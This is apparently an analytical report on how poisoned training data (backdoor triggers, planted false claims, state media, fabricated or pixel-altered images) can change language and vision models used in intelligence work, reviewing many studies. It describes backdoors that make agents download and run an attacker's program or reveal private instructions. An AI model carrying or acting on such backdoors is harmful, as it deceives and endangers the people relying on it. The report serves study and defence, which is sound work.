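The second firm belongs to Brad Parscale, a former campaign manager for Donald Trump, who has set up pro-Israel websites under a contract worth $46.5 million. Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026) reported in April that his team claimed success with popular AI systems but declined to publish any data. When Axios asked ChatGPT about Israel and Hamas in language from one of the sites, the answer cited none of them. Responsible Statecraft says that a July investigation by Drop Site found that Copilot and Gemini had been "successfully trained" on the sites. It gives no evidence about training, and chatbots that cite a site may only have found it through a search. Scott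 Stouffer, who runs the search-technology firm Market Brew, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly. A publisher can, however, arrange information so that the system is more likely to retrieve it.

That retrieval may omit Hanover's notice about its sponsor, which is at the foot of the page. A search tool may pass only a few matching paragraphs to a model, and the programs that extract text for training often drop page footers. An analyst who received a summary of a Hanover report without the notice would see an American-sounding institute with academic references, and would have to open the original to learn that a foreign government had paid for it.

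## How much planted text changes a language model

Reports on data poisoning often conflate three effects. A backdoor makes a model misbehave only when a trigger appears in its input. A false association makes the model wrong about one subject, such as who commands a militia, no matter who asks. A shift in stance changes how favourably the model writes about a broad subject, such as a government and its leaders, and can do so without any false statements.

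Each effect takes a different amount of text because the planted text has different competition. Suppose *p* planted documents and *h* honest ones deal with the same thing. As a rough guide, the planted version makes up this share of what the model has to learn from:

*p* / (*p* + *h*)

An attacker who installs a backdoor can choose a trigger that no honest document contains. Then *h* is zero and the share is 1, however large the rest of the training set is, so the attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the rule. For a false association, *h* is the honest text on that subject, which may be a dozen pages or several million. For a stance, *h* is everything written about the field. Because *h* differs between these cases, a number measured for a backdoor can't be applied to a false association or a stance. Models also generalise between similar texts, so the share doesn't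 predict what a model will write.

### What 250 documents did

The most quoted number in this field comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Earlier experiments had fixed the share of training data that was poisoned, for example at 0.1 per cent. Larger models train on more text, so an attacker has to plant more to reach the same share. Souly and colleagues instead fixed the number of poisoned documents.

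The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Half of the models, including all those in the two largest sizes, got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The largest models were therefore trained on 260 billion tokens. The other half, all in the two smallest sizes, got either half or twice as much text per weight. The researchers inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary document, followed by a trigger word and then several hundred random tokens.

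The team tested each model on 300 ordinary prompts, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of its output. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, and is very high for gibberish. An increase of 50 after the trigger already meant visibly damaged text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size. According to Anthropic's account of the study, the effect appeared suddenly in the two largest sizes, after a model had read somewhat more than 100 poisoned documents.

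The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 per cent of the largest models' training data. They taught the models only to produce gibberish after the trigger, and the models wrote normally without it. The random text in the documents contained no claims, so the experiment could not have taught the models a false one.

Some accounts describe a broader result than the study found. PC Gamer presented the study as showing that influencing a model's behaviour in general is much easier than people had thought. Nolan (2025), writing for Fortune, mentioned the trigger but said that a few files can teach a model harmful behaviour, which the study did not test in pretraining. Davies and Gal (2025), two of the study's co-authors, wrote in a summary that 250 documents are enough "regardless of model size or training data volume", which is true of the sizes tested. Anthropic limited the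 finding to simple, low-stakes backdoors and left open whether it holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

A propaganda network that publishes 250 pages claiming that a general has defected is therefore attempting a different attack, because its pages contain no trigger and compete with everything else written about the general. Anthropic also pointed out that an attacker's main difficulty is getting pages into the training set rather than producing enough of them, since someone who could guarantee that one page would be included could simply make it longer.

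Souly and colleagues also tested whether the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their rate for a second backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, from its halfway point with poison rates between 0.1 and 5 per cent. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples used in training. During at least 1,700 further steps of clean training, the backdoor slowly weakened, at a speed that depended on how the poison had been mixed in. They compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule from them.

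The fine-tuning experiment is closer to what an agency might do with its own data. The team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests but comply when a trigger followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how often the trigger worked. The same was true of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders can fine-tune through a paid service. On this evidence, an agency couldn't count on diluting a backdoor by collecting more honest posts.

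### Whether later training removes the effect

After instruction tuning, developers often train a model further on pairs of better and worse answers. Souly and colleagues acknowledged that they did not test whether their backdoors survive both steps. Some later work has credited them with showing that the backdoors do survive.

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether the effects of poisoned data survive later training. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent (100 million tokens) were poisoned, and then put the models through both kinds of later training with clean data. The poisoned documents imitated conversations between a user and a chatbot, using the layouts of five existing models but not that of the model under attack.

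Three of the four attacks left a measurable effect. One backdoor, which made models produce gibberish, worked on up to 100 per cent of prompts, and a second made models repeat their private instructions. A third was meant to make models answer dangerous requests. It did not make them measurably less safe after later training, but its trigger often made their answers incoherent. The fourth attack, which had no trigger, implanted false beliefs that also persisted.

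The gibberish backdoor was the only one for which the team looked for the lowest poisoning rate with a lasting effect. It persisted at 0.001 per cent, or about a million tokens, but not clearly at a tenth of that. Souly and colleagues' experiment used 420,000 tokens, which falls between the two, so the studies agree reasonably well, though they used different documents.

### Backdoors in models that take actions

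An analyst whose summary turned to gibberish would easily notice, report a fault and read the documents another way. A backdoor is more serious in an agent, a model that runs commands or operates other software. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoned pretraining data could make such an agent take a harmful action.

Researchers trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 per cent of it from planted documents. They then used clean data to train each model as an assistant that operates a computer through typed commands. This training included practice on real command-line tasks, with a reward for success. The backdoor was meant to make the assistant download and run a program from the attacker's server when it encountered the trigger.

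Hu and colleagues compared two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was an ordinary file path containing a certain company's name, which a user at that company might type anyway. They also compared two kinds of planted document. Some imitated conversations in which the assistant responds to the trigger, while others were ordinary technical texts that stated the rule as fact.

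The table gives the results for the largest model after all the later training. A prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the harmful command.

| Planted documents | Ordinary file path as trigger | Rare characters as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| State the rule as a fact | 92.7% | 10.5% |
| Imitate a conversation | 3.2% | 0.0% |

These figures are higher than the chance that a single answer would be harmful, because they are based on 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues justify this method by arguing that an agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs it to work only once. The poisoned models produced the command in at most 0.06 per cent of answers to prompts without the trigger. They also scored as well as clean models on ordinary ability tests, so those tests would not have revealed the backdoor.

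The low-rate result suggests that 250 planted documents would not always be enough. With 2,500 planted documents and the rare trigger, the largest model produced the command on 1.4 per cent of prompts, again with 32 attempts at each. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in a model three times the size. Planting documents at 20 times that rate gave only 0.8 per cent. The team trained one model at each rate and attributes the reversed order to chance. The backdoor still worked occasionally, but too rarely for an attacker to rely on it.

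Rare triggers are better suited to attacks on intelligence work than to most settings, because an agent that reads foreign websites will read pages an adversary wrote, and the adversary could put the trigger on any of them. This is an inference, and it applies only to agents with permission to run commands. A system such as OSIRIS, as the CIA has described it, summarises text without acting on it.

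### When the target text is not in the training set

In all these experiments, a defender who knew the trigger could have found the poisoned documents by searching for it. That search would not have worked in *Winter Soldier* (Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues, 2025), a study presented at a 2026 machine-learning conference. It made models learn a secret response to a secret prompt, neither of which appeared anywhere in the training data.

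This works because a model learns through small adjustments to its weights, and different texts can cause similar adjustments. The researchers used an optimisation program to find text that would change the weights in a way similar to training on the secret pair. This text had to make up less than 0.005 per cent of the tokens, and the models' scores on standard tests did not fall.

Bouaziz and colleagues wanted to help dataset owners find out who had trained on their data. An owner could plant a secret and later ask a model for it. In the researchers' tests, the probability of a model giving the right responses by chance was below 1 in 10⁵⁵.

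An attacker could use the same method to hide a backdoor from anyone who searches the data for it. However, the secrets were arbitrary sequences, and there is no evidence that the method can make a model repeat a particular story about a militia. It also requires specially computed text, whereas influence networks publish copied news articles. Searching a training set for known false claims is still worthwhile against those networks, but finding none would not prove that the set is free of planted text.

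### Planting a false claim

A false association is more useful than a backdoor to an adversary who wants to mislead analysts, because a false association affects anyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues tested false associations in their fourth attack, using 50 comparisons between products and 50 between facts. For the factual comparisons, they always planted the wrong answer. They wrote 50 versions of each question, planted 40, and used the other 10 to test which answer the model assigned a higher probability.

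The poisoned models consistently leaned towards the planted answers, even after later training. A model with 7 billion weights stated that California is larger than Texas and gave invented areas for both. If the 100 comparisons shared the planted text equally, each got about a million tokens, more than twice what Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor. Less planted text might also have worked, but the team tried only one rate of it for beliefs.

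A newer study weakens this result somewhat. Graf and colleagues planted preferences between companies at the same rate, and most of the effect disappeared after they trained their models into chatbots. The two teams planted different claims and trained their models differently afterward, so it is unclear how much of a planted preference a finished chatbot would keep.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Nature Medicine, 2025), Alber and colleagues added medical misinformation to training data for language models. The misinformation made up 0.001 per cent of the data, according to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. Harmful completions in response to adversarial prompts, which are designed to draw out bad answers, rose by 4.8 per cent, but scores on standard language tests did not change.

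NYU Langone, a New York hospital group, described this as a significantly greater risk of medical harm. A rise of 4.8 per cent is modest, though it could matter in a system that answers millions of questions. The effect is also much weaker than that of the gibberish backdoor Zhang and colleagues implanted at the same poisoning rate. The models and measurements differ too much for an exact comparison, but one would expect a weaker effect when planted claims have to compete with medical textbooks and journals.

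Planted pages compete with more genuine text on some subjects than on others. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in The Pile, a large public training dataset. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were the most common, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest. A thousand false pages would therefore make up a much larger share of the training text about a rarely mentioned medicine than of the text about blood pressure, even though their share of the whole dataset would be the same.

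### One campaign, three poison rates

The two ways of stating a poison rate can differ greatly. Suppose an adversary gets 500 pages into a training set of a billion documents. Those pages might all be about a major war or all about a minor militia.

| Part of the training set | Honest documents | Planted documents | Planted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000,000,000 | 500 | 0.00005% |
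| Pages about the war | 2,000,000 | 500 | 0.025% |
| Pages about the militia | 120 | 500 | 81% |

An engineer who saw only the first row would probably ignore the campaign. But an analyst who covers the militia would be using a model that had learned about the militia mostly from the adversary. The adversary would need more than eight million pages to reach the same 81 per cent for the war.

The 81 per cent share means that most of whatever the model learns about the militia will come from the adversary. It does not give the probability that the model will repeat the claim. A model may retain nothing about a militia that appears in 620 documents out of a billion, and then its answer will be a guess or "I don't know".

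Nobody seems to have published an experiment that varies planted text's share of the material on a small subject while keeping its share of the whole corpus constant. For intelligence work, that would be more informative than another test with a trigger.

### State media and the tone of answers

A government can also influence models without planting any particular claim. It can produce a large volume of favourable coverage of itself in a given language, much of it accurate, which then enters training sets. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2026) reports six studies of this, mainly on China, using searches of training data, an experiment and tests of commercial models.

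The team first searched CulturaX, an open multilingual training dataset, for Chinese state-coordinated media, meaning text that the state scripts or curates. They matched documents by shared runs of five words. About 3.1 million Chinese-language documents matched, which is 1.64 per cent of the total and 41 times the rate for Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the subjects the state cares about most, the share was up to 24 per cent, about 15 times the overall rate.

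By contrast, Li and colleagues found that state outlets supplied only 0.2 per cent of Chinese pages in FineWeb-2. They counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues counted matching text wherever it appeared. The datasets differ, but a gap this large suggests that most of the matching text is on other sites that reprint the outlets' articles or write from the same script. If so, a developer who blocked the official websites would leave most of it in the training set.

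Finding text in an open dataset doesn't prove that commercial developers trained on it. The second study therefore gave commercial models the first half of distinctive phrases from state media. The models completed 3 to 10 per cent of them, a rate at least as high as for phrases from ordinary web text. This is good evidence that the models' training data included the phrases, though not necessarily from a state website.

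To test whether such text can change a model's tone, the researchers trained Llama 2, with 13 billion weights, further on state-coordinated media. They then asked the original and retrained models about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics, and compared the answers. After only 6,400 documents, the retrained model gave the more pro-government answer to prompts in Chinese nearly 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent if the training had no effect. Answers in other languages shifted too, most of all in those with writing systems similar to Chinese, because a model breaks their text into some of the same tokens.

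The figure of 6,400 is as easy to misuse as 250. The team trained a finished model on a concentrated dose of one kind of text, whereas documents scattered through a web crawl would be diluted by millions of others. The experiment is a better guide to what might happen if an agency bought a model and trained it further on material from one country. If the agency used Chinese news to improve the model's Chinese, the model might also describe the Chinese leadership more flatteringly, even if no adversary had targeted the agency.

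In their remaining studies, Waight and colleagues tested commercial models whose training data they could not see. They asked the same questions about China in Chinese and English, and had nine people compare the answers without knowing which language each came from. The annotators judged the Chinese answer more favourable in 75.3 per cent of comparisons. The same pattern appeared when another language model judged answers to questions from real users. The team did most of this work in 2023 and 2024 and has since repeated the tests on newer models, with similar results.

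The last study compared 37 countries that each have one dominant language. In countries with less press freedom, models gave answers more favourable to the government in the country's own language than in English, while there was little difference in countries with a free press. As Waight and colleagues acknowledge, this is a correlation. Censorship also affects what private citizens and businesses write, and people who share a language may share opinions that didn't come from the government. The further-training experiment makes state media a plausible cause, but it doesn't show how much of the difference in commercial models comes from state media rather than other text in the language.

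An agency could easily overlook a shift in tone, for example in a summary that calls a crackdown "restoring stability" and leaves out the arrests. Asking a model the same question in two languages, as the researchers did, is an easy way to look for such a shift, but it won't reveal one if both answers lean the same way.

### The size of current models

All the models in the poisoning experiments are small by the standards of 2026. The largest had 13 billion weights, compared with 405 billion for the older Llama model that DFRLab examined. The difference in training data is even greater. The English part of FineWeb alone contains more than 15 trillion tokens, nearly 60 times as many as the largest model in Souly and colleagues' study was trained on. Nobody has shown that 250 documents would still work at that scale, where they would make up about one token in 36 million.

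In Hu and colleagues' tests with the ordinary trigger, the success rate rose from 13.1 per cent in the smallest model to 51.9 per cent in the middle one and 92.7 per cent in the largest. From this trend, they expect much larger models to be at least as vulnerable. They suggest that larger models are better at keeping a rarely seen link between trigger and command through later training. But the trend rests on three model sizes, all trained on the same amount of text. The experiments also left out a phase that developers now commonly add between pretraining and later training, in which they concentrate on high-quality data. That phase might weaken a backdoor or, if the planted text passes as high quality, strengthen it.

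Even less is known about false claims and stance at this scale. Leading models get much more training after their initial training than the models in the experiments did. Many also search the web before answering, so a user may never see what the model would have answered without searching. Tests of finished products can reveal a slant, as Waight and colleagues' did, but outsiders can't remove the suspect text from a commercial model's training data and retrain the model to see what changes.

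Agencies do not always use the largest models. An agency that needs to work on a closed network or process millions of posts cheaply might well choose an open-weight model with about 8 billion weights, a size within the range researchers have tested.

Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2024 that developers of large models plant harmless backdoors in their own training data at several poison rates, then check which ones remain in the finished model. This would help show how much planted text it takes to change a large model, but no developer of a leading model appears to have published the results of such a test.

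## Planted and altered images

Intelligence agencies also use models to sort photographs, find objects in satellite images and describe pictures. Someone trying to mislead these models can plant an image of something that never happened, such as damage to an airfield that nobody attacked. They can also publish a genuine photograph with a false caption, date or place, or make small changes to its pixels that people overlook but a model learns from.

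An expert who looks closely may spot an invented building, but can't tell from a genuine photograph of a bombed bridge alone that its caption gives the wrong country. An expert may also miss altered pixels, even when the caption is accurate, but this attack works only if the changes survive every website and program that handles the file.

### Fabricated satellite images

*Deep fake geography?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes how to generate satellite images with landscape features that don't exist, and proposes a way to detect them. According to Binghamton University, where one of the researchers works, the team combined images of Tacoma, Washington, with images of Seattle and Beijing, then looked for differences between the false images and real ones. Zhao's slide presentation *Deep Fake Geography?* (2022) quotes a warning about such fakes from Todd Myers of the US National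 Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, who said others were "already doing it".

A detector built for the images of 2021 may not work on those of 2026, because each new generator leaves different traces.

Fake satellite images spread widely during the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. In *Fake AI satellite imagery spurs US-Iran war disinformation*, Chopra (2026) reported for the news agency AFP that the Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, had posted "before" and "after" images of a devastated US base in Qatar. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* examined what appears to be the same pair, which supposedly showed a destroyed radar at Al Udeid Air Base. The "before" image was a Google Maps view of a US naval base in Bahrain. The "after" image was an AI-generated version of that view, with added damage and some buildings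 that were not in the original. Google's detection tool, SynthID, found a hidden watermark showing that Google's AI had made at least part of it.

Al Jazeera had reported on 1 March that two ballistic missiles struck Al Udeid. The post was therefore right that Iran had hit the base, but its images showed invented damage to a base in another country. A fact-checker who only asked whether the attack had happened would have missed the fake damage. Hvylya's *Real satellite images vanish over the Middle East*, which relies on The Economist, says the image showed a base in Bahrain. That matches the location of the original view but not the one the newspaper claimed.

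Another fake showed the outline of an aircraft painted on the ground in Iran, which US forces had supposedly bombed by mistake. *Image claiming U.S. struck painted fighter jets at an Iranian base*, a fact-check by Islam, reports that a Facebook page posted the image on 6 March and traces it to Google's AI tools. The version of AFP's story in Dawn says that gibberish coordinates in the image helped expose it. It also quotes a researcher who thought that some other fakes were made by manually adding signs of damage to a real satellite image. A detector that looks only for traces of AI would probably miss those.

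Fact-checkers can establish that an image is fake and where people shared it, but outsiders can tell whether a copy later entered a training set only if the developer publishes its data. Developers could have collected the fakes from X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads, or from news sites that republished them to debunk them.

### False captions, dates and places

Mislabelling a genuine picture takes no technical skill. For example, someone can post a photograph of an old explosion and say it happened this morning in another city. A model trained on the post learns what a real explosion looks like but associates it with the wrong place.

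Location data can also be false. Many phones store their GPS position in each photograph's metadata, the information saved with the file. Investigators use metadata to check where and when someone took a picture, but Ray Goswami warns that it has become easier to falsify. Both sides in the Russia–Ukraine war have used false GPS data to mislead drones and other weapons, and false signals affected flights at Delhi's main airport in late 2025. A phone that receives a false signal could record the wrong location in a photograph without its owner knowing.

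Ray Goswami writes about deceiving investigators and weapons, but false positions could also affect training data. Suppose an agency uses a rule that labels each photograph with the place nearest its recorded position. If a false signal makes every phone in a port record its position as an airfield 30 kilometres away, the rule will label pictures of ships as pictures of the airfield. These weak labels would be wrong even though the rule worked as the agency intended and honest people took the photographs.

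### How a model learns to match pictures and words

Captions matter most to models that learn directly from them. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. Developers train these models on millions of pictures from the web, each paired with its accompanying text, so nobody has to label the pictures by hand.

The model has two parts. One part, *f*, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other, *g*, turns a caption into a list of the same length. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a similarity score:

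*similarity* = *f*(picture) · *g*(caption)

The model trains on the pairs in batches of, for example, 1,024. Each batch adjusts the model's weights to raise each picture's score with its own caption and lower its scores with the other 1,023 captions. After enough batches, pictures of ships score highly with captions about ships.

The finished model can then sort pictures into categories that nobody trained it on. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a photograph shows a ferry or a landing ship. The model scores the photograph against "a photo of a ferry" and "a photo of a landing ship" and picks the description with the higher score. If the scores are 0.30 and 0.22, the result is "ferry". To change the result to "landing ship", an attacker has to get that photograph into the training data with captions about landing ships, so that training moves the photograph's numbers towards those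 of the captions.

A model can learn a false association even from an accurate caption. *Fact check* (2026), from the German broadcaster DW, shows a fake image captioned "This is not a real satellite image of the Persian Gulf". Models trained on captioned images often handle "not" poorly, so one trained on this pair might learn to associate the fake with satellite images of the Persian Gulf.

### Three false pairs in three million

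Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, tested how many false picture-caption pairs it takes to mislead such a model. They used the three million captioned pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M. For each test, they chose a random picture and a random wrong label, such as "basketball", and added copies of the picture with captions containing that word. They trained 32 models and counted how many gave the picture that label.

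With only three false pairs, or 0.0001 per cent of the dataset, the attack worked 40 per cent of the time. There were 1,000 possible labels, so a model would almost never have assigned the planted one by chance. However, the attack succeeded on only about 13 of 32 models, so the true rate could easily be 10 or 15 percentage points higher or lower. The models went through the dataset 30 times, which gave the three pairs more influence than their number suggests.

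The captions had to vary because, if an attacker always uses the same one, the model can raise the similarity score by changing the numbers that represent the caption instead of those that represent the picture. When many different captions share one picture, it is easier for the model to change the picture's numbers.

Carlini and Terzis repeated the test on a dataset of 15 million pictures, where 15 false pairs worked 20 per cent of the time. The attack needed five times as many false pairs and succeeded half as often, so the dataset's size gave some protection, though the researchers describe the attack as not much harder.

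This attack changes the model's answer for one picture that the attacker has chosen in advance, so it wouldn't make the model mistake every landing ship for a ferry. An adversary who plans to release a particular photograph later could use the attack to make analysts' software misread it, provided that he can plant copies before the model's training begins, but nobody has reported such a case.

Carlini and Terzis also tested a backdoor that could work on any picture. Its trigger was a checkerboard patch covering about 0.5 per cent of the picture. They put the patch on 300 pictures, or 0.01 per cent of the dataset, and gave them all captions about the same thing. The trained model assigned the planted label to half of the new pictures that carried the patch. It had learned to treat the patch as the most important thing in a picture, so the similarity between two unrelated pictures rose from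 its normal level of about 0.1 to 0.78 when both carried the patch.

The number of poisoned pictures again mattered more than their share of the dataset. With 300 patched pictures, the backdoor was about as strong in a dataset of three million as in one of 50,000. With 75, it weakened once the dataset grew beyond a million. Larger models were also easier to poison. A model with one million weights never learned the backdoor, one with five million sometimes did, and one with 30 million always did, though all three are tiny by current standards.

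The researchers inserted the false pairs into the dataset themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how many pictures someone would have to post to get three into a crawl. They also assumed that the attacker writes the captions. A person who buys an expired domain can replace the pictures but not the captions, which may help explain why the later test on LAION-400M used 1,000 images per target.

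### Later work on models that describe pictures

*Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) reviews later research that builds on both results, including triggers that attackers design to change the model's numbers as much as possible, and attacks on models that several organisations train together. It gives the poison rate in Carlini and Terzis's experiment as less than 0.1 per cent, which is correct, but they reported 0.01 per cent.

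An analyst today is more likely to use a vision-language model, which generates text about an image. *BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a set of tests for backdoors in these models. The planted behaviours include refusing to answer, inserting harmful text and substituting one concept for another. In intelligence work, a substitution would probably be the hardest of these to notice, because the description would still read normally.

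The tests use LLaVA-1.5, an open model, fine-tuned on data in which up to 5 per cent of the examples are poisoned. That maximum is 500 times the rate in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor test. An attacker is very unlikely to poison 5 per cent of a web crawl, but could plausibly poison that share of a small set of examples that an agency downloads to adapt a model to its own work.

*CBV* (2026) assumes that the attacker releases a poisoned image dataset in a public repository, knows nothing about the models that others will train on it and has no other influence over the training. The method is designed to make the poisoned images look natural, so that a person who inspects the dataset before using it sees nothing wrong.

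### How small changes to pixels mislead a model

An attacker can also keep the caption accurate and change the picture. Shafahi and colleagues described the classic method, feature collision, in *Poison Frogs!* (2018). A model reduces each picture to a list of features, and two pictures that look different to a person can have nearly the same features.

Suppose an attacker wants a model to mistake a certain photograph of a missile launcher for an ordinary truck. He starts with a photograph of a truck and adjusts its pixels until the model extracts nearly the same features from it as from the launcher. As a formula, he looks for the picture *x* that makes this sum as small as possible:

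‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*t*)‖² + *β*‖*x* − *b*‖²

Here *t* is the launcher, *b* is the original photograph of the truck and *f* gives the features. The first term pulls the picture's features towards the launcher's, the second keeps its appearance close to the truck's, and *β* sets the balance between them. The attacker publishes the result as a picture of a truck, and anyone who checks the label will agree with it. A model trained on the picture learns to associate these features with the label "truck", so it may give the launcher the same label.

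The attacker needs a model to calculate the features. If he doesn't have the victim's model, he has to use a similar one and hope both extract roughly the same features. According to Carlini and Terzis, earlier backdoor attacks with correct labels had to poison about 1 per cent of the training data on average, which would have meant poisoning a million pictures in CLIP's training set.

Nightshade, a tool from the University of Chicago, applies a similar idea to models that generate pictures. Shan and colleagues presented it in 2023 as a way for artists to discourage AI companies from training on their work without permission. For example, it might change a picture of a dog so that a model extracts the features of a cat, while leaving the caption as "dog". A generator trained on enough of these pictures starts to produce cats when someone asks for a dog.

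Fewer than 100 altered pictures were enough to corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator. This can work because even a very large dataset contains few pictures of most individual subjects, much as a data void contains few pages. However, the figure is for corrupting a single prompt in a generator, so it is a poor guide to how many pictures would mislead a model that recognises vehicles.

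In 2025 researchers from Cambridge, Darmstadt and San Antonio presented LightShed, a program that finds Nightshade's changes and removes them. In their tests it recognised altered pictures with 99.98 per cent accuracy. If it also wrongly flagged 0.02 per cent of clean pictures, a dataset of a billion would lose about 200,000, a small loss. But LightShed learned from examples that anyone can make, because Nightshade is a public tool. If an intelligence service developed its own method and kept it secret, defenders would have no comparable examples to learn from.

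### Backdoors in overhead imagery

Researchers have also tested backdoors in models that classify aerial and satellite images. Brewer and colleagues carried out the first such study, according to the review *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (2022). They put a white square of 25 by 25 pixels in a corner of some training images and changed the labels. The attack's success rate ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, depending on which categories they tried to confuse.

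*Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi, 2022) describes a trigger that, unlike a white square, is hard to notice. The method separates an image into broad patterns of light and colour and fine details such as edges. It then mixes the broad patterns of a second image into those of the first, in a ratio of 40 to 60, and leaves the first image's details unchanged. The result looks almost the same as the original.

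In *Sub-Band Backdoor Attack in Remote Sensing Imagery*, Islam, Wu and colleagues (2024) used images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites, which record 13 bands of the spectrum, including infrared, which people can't see. They tried placing a square in all of the bands or only some.

| Experiment | Dataset | Poison rate | Trigger | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dräger and colleagues | UC Merced, 2,100 aerial images in 21 categories | 30% | Second image mixed in faintly | 88–92% |
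| Dräger and colleagues | AID, 10,000 Google Earth images in 30 categories | 30% | Second image mixed in faintly | 97–98% |
| Islam and colleagues | EuroSAT, about 27,000 satellite images in 10 categories | 10% | Square, 2 to 10 pixels wide | 99–100% |

The two studies measured success differently. Dräger and colleagues counted any wrong answer, including mistakes the model would have made anyway, while Islam and colleagues counted only the planted answer, "river". The poisoned models in Islam and colleagues' study were about as accurate as clean ones on ordinary images, while those in the other study lost up to 3.4 percentage points of accuracy.

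These poison rates are thousands of times higher than those in the experiments with captions. The rates were also fixed in advance, so the results don't show how little poison would have been enough. Someone posting pictures on social media could hardly supply 30 per cent of a training set, so the results mainly apply to an attacker who supplies the whole dataset. Islam and colleagues assume that the attacker also trains the model, for instance as a contractor to a small company or a local government.

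An attack with the faint trigger is also easier to detect than it seems, because the attacker had to change the labels. About 315 of the 1,050 images in the UC Merced training set had the wrong label. A person who looked at 20 images from the set at random would expect to find about six obvious mistakes, such as a harbour labelled as a road junction, even though the trigger itself would be invisible.

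Checking the labels works less well when the model uses image data that the reviewer can't see. Islam and colleagues also put the square only in seven bands that an ordinary colour picture doesn't use, and the attack still succeeded every time. A person looking at the colour version would see a motorway labelled as a river, but not the square. Four automatic defences found the backdoor in only 6 of 36 tests when the square was in all the bands.

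A backdoor is useful to an adversary only if the trigger appears in the images that the agency later analyses. If the agency gets those images from a satellite, the adversary can't edit them and has to put the trigger on the ground. UC Merced's images show 0.3 metres per pixel, so a square 25 pixels wide would be 7.5 metres wide on the ground, about the size of a large tarpaulin. EuroSAT's images show 10 metres per pixel, so the squares would be 20 to 100 metres wide. The experiments also put the square in the same corner of every image, but an adversary on the ground can't control where an image's edges will fall.

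Experiments with ordinary photographs suggest that this step is difficult. *BadDet+* (2026) cites work showing that digital triggers carry over poorly to real objects such as traffic signs, although adding photographs of physical triggers to the training data helps. *CIS-BA* (2025) also says that the need to edit images limits these attacks outside the laboratory. Other researchers have used real objects as triggers, including a T-shirt and a basketball. In some of these attacks the model stops detecting the object, which is the result an army would want when hiding its vehicles.

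### What resizing and compression remove

Pictures from social media have usually been processed several times before they reach a model. The platform shrinks and compresses the file, other users may post screenshots of it, and the developer shrinks it again to fit the model. This processing doesn't affect an invented scene or a false caption, so a picture of a burning base still shows a burning base at a quarter of its original size.

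Small triggers are more fragile. In Carlini and Terzis's tests on pictures 224 pixels wide, a 4-by-4-pixel patch worked but a 2-by-2 patch didn't. If an attacker posts a photograph 1,200 pixels wide, the patch has to be about 21 pixels wide to measure four after the developer shrinks the picture to 224. Compression would blur it further.

Changes to an image's broad patterns should last longer, because compression mostly discards fine detail. Dräger and colleagues resized every image to 256 by 256 pixels before passing it to their models, which shrank AID's images to less than half their width. If the trigger was already in the images by then, it survived the resizing, though this is much milder than several rounds of compression on different platforms.

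Nightshade's developers say its effect survives cropping, compression and screenshots. The fakes from the Gulf are some indirect evidence that hidden changes can last, since AAP reported that Google's tool could still find the watermark in an image that had spread on social media. But Google designed its watermark to survive such treatment, and detecting a signal is easier than using it to change what a model learns.

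Resizing can be part of the attack. A program that shrinks a picture may calculate each new pixel from only a few of the old ones. An attacker who knows which pixels the program uses can set them to form a second picture, which is hard to see at full size but appears when the program shrinks the file. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) tested this on part of PubFig, a dataset of celebrity photographs. A reviewer would see a correctly labelled picture of one person, while the model would train on a picture of somebody else under the first person's name.

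With 30 of these disguised pictures among 4,921, the backdoor worked 95.4 per cent of the time. The 30 pictures were only 0.61 per cent of the whole set, but they all carried the name of one person and made up about a third of that person's 90 pictures. The attack also depends on the developer shrinking the original file in the way the attacker expects. If a platform had already resized the file, it would probably have destroyed the hidden picture.

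### Social media images and purchased satellite imagery

An agency can avoid many of these problems by buying imagery directly from a satellite operator, such as Planet Labs or Vantor. Outsiders can't add pictures to the operator's archive without breaking in, and each image comes with a record of when and where the satellite took it. Social media platforms often remove such information from pictures users upload. Content credentials, which record a picture's origin, could restore some of it.

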